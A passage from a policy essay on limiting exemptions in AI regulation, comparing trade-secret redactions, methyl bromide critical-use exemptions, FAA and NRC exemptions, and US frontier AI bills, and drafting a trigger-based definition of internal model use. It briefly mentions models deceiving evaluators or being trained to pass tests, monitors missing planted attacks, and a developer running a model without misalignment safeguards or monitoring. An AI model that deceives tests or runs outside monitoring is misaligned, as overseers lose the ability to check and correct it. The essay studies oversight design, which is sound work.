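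They also found that the rate of withholding was about a quarter as high when companies used a different layout for the form. The usual form listed each ingredient under the branded product that contained it, so a competitor could work out the product's recipe. The alternative, called the systems approach, put all the products in one list and all the ingredients in another. Residents could still learn what had gone into the well, but competitors could not easily tell which product an ingredient came from.

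Some of that difference may come from which companies chose the new layout. Baker Hughes, a large supplier, adopted it in 2014 as part of a policy of disclosing every ingredient, so it probably would have withheld less under the old layout too. The new layout also did not end the secrecy. In a 2023 study of forms from 2014 to 2021, Vivian Underhill and colleagues counted about 7.2 billion pounds of ingredients that companies had labelled proprietary. That total covers years before and after FracFocus revised its form, so it does not show whether the revision helped.

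Wyoming required companies to justify their trade secret claims to a state official. When environmental groups asked for the withheld names, the official refused. In 2014 the state's supreme court adopted a narrow definition of a trade secret and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the claims. SB 53 does not require a developer to justify a redaction to any official before publishing.

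### What real secrets justify

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. A description of how someone got around a filter could help the next attacker, and details of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. Publishing an efficient training method could speed up less careful developers. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is therefore partly about safety, but it also suits the company commercially, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives.

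A real secret justifies withholding the dangerous or valuable detail from the public. It rarely justifies withholding that detail from a regulator or a vetted assessor bound to confidentiality, unless they could not store it securely. It also does not normally justify hiding the conclusion, the fact that something is missing, or how much the missing information matters. METR was able to publish all three about Anthropic's research.

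The fracturing forms suggest that companies can sometimes disclose more if they separate the safety information from the recipe. An AI developer could publish how much faster its models are improving than a year ago without revealing the computing power or training method behind the change. It could report how often a monitor missed a planted attack without describing the attacks. This will not always work. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they protected. In such cases the public has to rely on someone who has seen the original.

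## How exceptions can be limited

Several of the exceptions in older industries grew far beyond the cases that had justified them. Each either lacked a check that might have slowed its growth or had one that was easy to satisfy. Seven kinds of check recur across regulated industries, and most could also work for AI.

### Seven limits

| Limit | How it works | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
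| Purpose test applied by someone else | A court or regulator compares the activity's design and scale with its stated aim | Japan's whaling programme ran for years under the label of research | The reviewer needs expertise, and a written plan to judge against |
| Cap on quantity | A fixed total limits how much activity can be exempt | The biofuel obligation waived for small refineries rose almost tenfold in four years | Any number is partly arbitrary, and a good case may come after others have used up the total |
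| Decision-maker who does not benefit | A regulator, assessor or treaty body approves the exception | OpenAI decided for itself whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed its misalignment safeguards | Outsiders know less and take longer |
| Notice before use | The user tells an authority what it plans to do | Food companies declared about 1,000 ingredients safe without telling the FDA | Paperwork and delay, even for harmless cases |
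| Compensating safeguards | The user adopts a substitute protection | OpenAI's hacking test ran without monitoring as well as without filters | Money and staff, and the substitute may become permanent |
| Expiry date | The exception ends unless someone justifies it again | Old American coal plants kept their exemption for decades | Companies cannot plan as far ahead, and renewals take up officials' time |
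| Public record of uses | An authority publishes who used the exception and how much | The EU's research exclusions leave no trace, so nobody can estimate the exempt share | It may reveal secrets or discourage legitimate use |

A limit on exceptions is often weak unless it is combined with another. The EPA's emergency pesticide approvals expired, but the agency kept renewing them. Small refineries had to apply for waivers to an agency that gained nothing from granting them, but the number of waivers wasn't capped, so a new administration could grant far more.

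Caps work better for chemicals than for AI. A tonne of an ozone-destroying gas does about the same damage whoever releases it, but a single AI model could do more harm than a thousand others. An experiment can still be dangerous even if a cap on users or computing power keeps it small.

### Methyl bromide

One treaty exemption combined all seven limits. Methyl bromide is a fumigant that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. It also kills pests in flour mills and stored food, and it destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1997 to end most uses in developed countries by 2005 and in developing countries by 2015. They allowed exemptions for *critical uses* on strict conditions:

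- Losing methyl bromide for that use would significantly disrupt the market.
- The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.
- The user has taken all feasible steps to reduce both the amount used and the emissions.
- Existing stocks cannot meet the need.
- The country is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

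In the United States, growers apply for an exemption by September 15 each year, according to the EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. If a use meets the criteria, the government asks the other countries in the treaty to authorize it. A committee of technical experts examines each country's request and recommends an amount. Its reviews are public, including the one in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The countries then decide together how many tonnes to authorize for each use, normally for a single year.

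The system began generously. For 2005, the countries authorized about 16,050 tonnes for the developed world, of which the United States received about 60%. These are the American amounts, compared with the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes that *Other Regulatory Information*, an archived American government page, gives:

| Year | Authorized for the US (tonnes) | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
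| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 32% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2012 | 994 | 4% |
| 2014 | 442 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% |

By 2024 only one exemption remained in the world. The decision, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), allowed Canada 3.857 tonnes, minus available stocks, for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit farms. That was about 1/4,000 of the 2005 total.

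Few people would have predicted this in 2005. The campaign group PANNA attacked the American exemptions in *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole*. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that chemical companies said they could not foresee effective chemical substitutes for every use in the near term. The American request was so large that countries had already had to hold a special meeting in March 2004, where they capped new American production for 2005 at 30% of the baseline and left the rest to come from stocks.

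The outside decision-makers had limited legal power. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce the amounts the countries had agreed under the treaty, though the United States still kept reducing its requests. Countries also do not always follow the experts. According to UNEP, they acknowledged at a later meeting that all of them "should strive to respect" the experts' results, which suggests that some had not.

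### What else reduced the exemptions

The yearly review was only one cause of the fall. Growers adopted other fumigants and used plastic films to hold the gas in the soil, so they needed less of it. Some grew plants without soil or grafted crops onto resistant roots. The European Union stopped requesting critical uses after 2008 and banned the chemical's remaining uses in 2010 under its own laws. In developing countries, the treaty's Multilateral Fund paid for new fumigants, technologies and practices, as UNEP's *Methyl bromide* describes. American users could also draw on old stocks. For 2008, the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007) set separate amounts for new production and for these stocks, so a fall in authorized production overstates the early fall in use.

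The same treaty also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods just before export. This exemption has no cap and needs no yearly approval from the other countries. Worldwide use for these purposes has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, while critical uses have almost disappeared. This suggests that the limits on critical uses mattered, but the two exemptions also differ in other ways. Importing countries often demand the quarantine or pre-export treatment, so a replacement has to satisfy them as well as the exporter. Some quarantine uses may also be harder to replace.

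The limits and the alternatives probably reinforced each other. Farmers who might lose the exemption next year had a reason to try new methods, and companies developing those methods could expect customers. Each successful method made it harder for the next applicant to show that nothing else would work. An AI company applying for a yearly exemption from monitoring would face similar pressure if a rival had found a cheap monitor. The approach would work poorly if nobody was developing an alternative.

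### Aviation and nuclear power

American aviation law makes the applicant show that an exception is safe. Anyone can petition the FAA for an exemption from a particular rule. The petition must explain how the exemption would benefit the public, and either why it would not reduce safety or how the applicant would provide a level of safety at least equal to the rule's. The applicant should file at least 120 days before needing the exemption. The FAA normally publishes a summary and invites comments, but it can skip this step, for example if it has already granted a nearly identical petition. Exemptions usually come with conditions and an end date.

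Publishing exemption requests lets people object before a decision is made. In late 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for the 737 MAX 7, whose engine covers could overheat and break if pilots left the anti-ice system on too long in dry air. Boeing proposed to rely on pilots to turn the system off in time while it developed a permanent fix. Senator Tammy Duckworth and others objected, and Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew off a different MAX in flight.

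The FAA also grants many exemptions when its rules don't suit a new technology. Between September 2014 and August 2016, it gave more than 5,000 to commercial drone operators, who otherwise had to follow rules written for aircraft with pilots on board. The exemptions let them operate under conditions such as keeping the drone in sight. So many similar requests showed that the rules needed changing, and general drone rules then replaced most of the exemptions.

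The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can exempt a reactor from a rule only if the exemption is lawful, poses no undue risk to public health and safety, and is consistent with national security. Special circumstances must also justify the exemption. For example, a plant might show that the rule would not serve its purpose in this case, that compliance would cost far more than the commission expected when it wrote the rule, or that it needs only temporary relief after a good-faith effort to comply. High cost can therefore be a reason for an exemption, but only if the plant also meets the safety requirement.

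Neither agency appears to publish what share of requests it grants. The figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because companies can withdraw weak requests or never file them. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office reported that the nuclear commission had no central database of its exemptions from fire rules or of long-running substitute measures. Some plants had relied for long periods on *fire watches*, in which workers patrol for signs of fire, instead of making repairs. A compensating safeguard can therefore also become routine if it has no expiry date.

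Under the aviation procedure, OpenAI would have had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was as safe without the disputed safeguards as with them. This would be very hard to show for AI, because developers still disagree about how to measure the risks and lack the decades of accident records that aviation has. A regulator would probably have to accept a good substitute safeguard instead of proof.

### Options for internal use

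Kwon and Casper examined how regulators could close gaps in the regulation of models that companies use only in-house. They set out the trade-offs without recommending a particular solution.

Kwon and Casper would address unclear scope by looking at what a system does, whatever the company calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria track risk closely, but regulators would depend on the company to report its use of the system truthfully. The alternative is a mechanical threshold, such as the total computation spent on running the model. Kwon and Casper consider this harder to game, though computation may not track risk closely.

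For models that keep changing, regulators could require a new assessment after a warning sign, such as sophisticated deception in a test, a new high-stakes use or a pattern of incidents. Companies might then train models to pass the tests, and regulators would need to update the criteria regularly. Regulators could also require companies to keep continuous records of changes to a model, inspect those records periodically and use automated monitoring. More intensive oversight is more burdensome, and the government needs staff who can understand the records.

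Regulators also need better information. California could ask developers for the test data and methods behind the confidential summaries they submit under SB 53. The state would need secure storage and expert staff, but banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle secrets of this kind.

All of these options need penalties to back them up. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on external deployment until the company complies internally. The ban could work even if the internal model is never released, as long as it covers the company's other products. But a regulator has to discover the violation first, and employees may be the only reliable source. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act.

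### Three proposals in Congress

Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee in July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which would have overridden state laws such as SB 53. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

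| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Company frameworks and audits, with outside verification of the largest developers | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government standards, with evaluators inside companies |
| Models used only in-house | The July version covers them in frameworks, risk reports and emergency orders | May escape approval, if approval is needed only for release | Testing before internal deployment |
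| Exceptions | July version: size tiers, lawful federal activity, publicly accessible information, deception in designed tests | Early accounts name none | The sponsors' announcement names none |
| Start | July version: three sets of detailed rules due within 180 days | Early accounts give no date | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |

FRONTIER's July version defined size by spending as well as revenue, which partly fixes the weakness in SB 53's revenue test. To count as large, a developer needed revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. This would cover a company with modest sales and a huge training budget, but not a start-up that spent $5 billion before selling anything. The new official in charge could widen the exemption for smaller developers by raising the thresholds, but apparently only Congress could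 lower them.

The July version also put expiry dates on the government's powers. A provisional emergency order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits on official power are well designed, but the summary includes nothing similar for developers' exemptions.

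The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending to hire a verification organization, which would see unredacted records. Developers would choose their own verifiers, much as food manufacturers choose their expert panels. As a partial safeguard, the government would license the verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year. Verifiers would have a lot of discretion, because they would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

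SAFE AI closes the most exceptions. It covers internal deployment directly, and Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government's testing centre limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. But the delay before most of its measures start is itself an exception for everyone. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

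Frontier developers may face outside checks sooner through the White House's SI Force, which has given them until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Rewriting "use it extensively internally"

SB 53 leaves this phrase for companies to define in their own frameworks. A better definition would have to be in the law itself, because a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, as the advocacy group ARI points out. Lawmakers could replace the phrase with something like this:

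1. *Trigger.* A large frontier developer uses a frontier model extensively internally once any of the following is true over a period of 30 days: more than 100 people use it for their work; it performs more than 10^23 computing operations; or it can change live software, training data or security settings without a person approving each change.
2. *Counting.* The developer counts together all versions built from the same trained model, and all use by affiliates and contractors. It keeps records of users, computation and approvals for five years.
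3. *Notice.* The developer notifies the state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence, at least seven days before it expects to meet a trigger, or within 72 hours of meeting one unexpectedly. The notice describes the model, its permissions and its safeguards.
4. *Interim safeguards.* From the day it meets a trigger, the developer monitors everything the model does with software tools, restricts its access to what the work requires, and has staff on duty who can stop it.
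5. *Expiry.* The developer may use the model on these terms for 60 days. By then it must either send the office a full assessment of catastrophic risk or reduce use below every trigger. The office may grant one extension of 30 days. A new version does not restart the clock.
6. *Record.* Each year the office publishes the number of notices, extensions and late assessments.

The numbers are illustrative, and the state would need evidence from developers to set them. The draft has no exemption for research because the same model may do research and product work on the same day. It combines the two approaches that Kwon and Casper describe, with two mechanical triggers and one, about live software, that depends on what the model can do.

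Running a model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^12 operations per token. Such a model would therefore reach the trigger of 10^23 operations if it processed 100 billion tokens in 30 days.

### A small experiment and a determined evader

Suppose ten researchers want to study how well a new model finds errors in code. Each runs five agents for eight hours a day over 20 working days, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second:

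50 agents × 50 tokens × 28,800 seconds × 20 days ≈ 1.4 × 10^9 tokens

This takes about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, or 1.4% of the limit. Even if reading code took ten times as much computation as writing it, the team would stay well below the limit. The agents work on a copy of the code, so they cannot change live software. The team does not have to give notice and can start the same day, and its only new task is to keep the records.

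If the researchers later want the agents to fix live code, they can approve each change themselves or send a notice and wait a week. A week is a long delay for an urgent repair, but the researchers can avoid it by approving the change themselves.

Now suppose another developer wants to use a model heavily without ever meeting the definition.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide 300 users among four teams | All 300 count |
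| Retrain the model every week under a new name | The versions count together, and the clock keeps running |
| Give the work to a contractor | The contractor's use counts |
| Replace most users with 20,000 agents | The agents reach 100 billion tokens in about 28 hours |
| Have one employee approve every change | The trigger for live software does not apply, but the approval records may expose the practice |
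| Train a smaller model on the first one's answers | The new model may not be a frontier model, so the rule may not cover it |

Approval without real review is hard to rule out in a definition. If one person approves 5,000 changes in an eight-hour day, each gets less than six seconds, which an inspector could see in the records. But the inspector would need a reason to look, and the developer could spread the approvals over more staff.

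The biggest gap is that developers can avoid the rule by training a smaller model. Lawmakers could extend the rule to any model trained mainly on a frontier model's output, but this might cover thousands of harmless models.

A developer could also lie about its totals, but this would be riskier than stretching an undefined word, because a false count is easier to prove than an unreasonable reading of "extensively". Protecting any employee who reports a false count, not only those who work on critical risks, would make detection more likely.

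In the earlier example, a model drifts from experiment to everyday use, and in April the developer lets it change the software that trains other models. Unless people approved each change, the developer would have met a trigger by then. The present wording sets no such date.

At a large AI company, most of the very useful models would meet a trigger within weeks. The office might receive dozens of notices a year and would need staff who could understand them. If it only filed them, the rule would burden developers with little benefit to the public.

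### Flexibility and limits

Inflexible rules may not last, and some never take effect. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when the downsides of keeping it looked too great, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan needed months of intense negotiation to agree on a discussion draft of an earlier frontier AI bill, according to LawAI. Adding seven limits to every exception could give opponents more reasons to vote against a bill.

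This is a strong argument for having exceptions but a weaker one against limiting them. In 1997, governments moved the methyl bromide treaty's deadline for developed countries from 2010 to 2005, and at the same meeting they set the terms for exempting critical uses. The prospect of exemptions probably made the earlier date easier to accept. The exemptions initially allowed the United States more than a third of its baseline, and yearly reviews reduced that share as alternatives improved.

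Four of the limits leave a developer nearly as free to act as before. A notice requirement lets it go ahead after telling someone, and in an emergency it could tell them afterwards. Compensating safeguards let the work continue in a safer form. A public record only prevents the developer from keeping the exception secret, and the record can leave out technical details. An expiry date lets the developer use the exception in full until then, and the developer can apply again if the reason still holds.

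Caps and outside approval limit exceptions more tightly. Officials can make a cap more flexible by revising it every year, as the treaty's members did. Urgent work can start before it is approved, as under the EU's 24-hour rule for live facial recognition. A purpose test applied afterwards doesn't delay anyone, but it leaves developers unsure whether their projects are lawful. They could reduce that risk by filing a short research plan before they start.

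Anthropic's dropped pause might have gone differently if an outside body had been able to grant derogations. The company could have asked for six months to finish its protections against theft, under extra monitoring and with a public decision at the end. But no such body existed, and even if one had existed and refused, the company could still have gone ahead because its policy was voluntary.

For a new AI rule, lawmakers could start by requiring notice, basic monitoring and an expiry date for any exception, since these impose little burden. They could set caps once the notices show how much companies use the exception. This approach would be too permissive at first for an activity that could cause a catastrophe on its first day. Companies should need approval before using an exception for such an activity, even though some useful work would have to wait.
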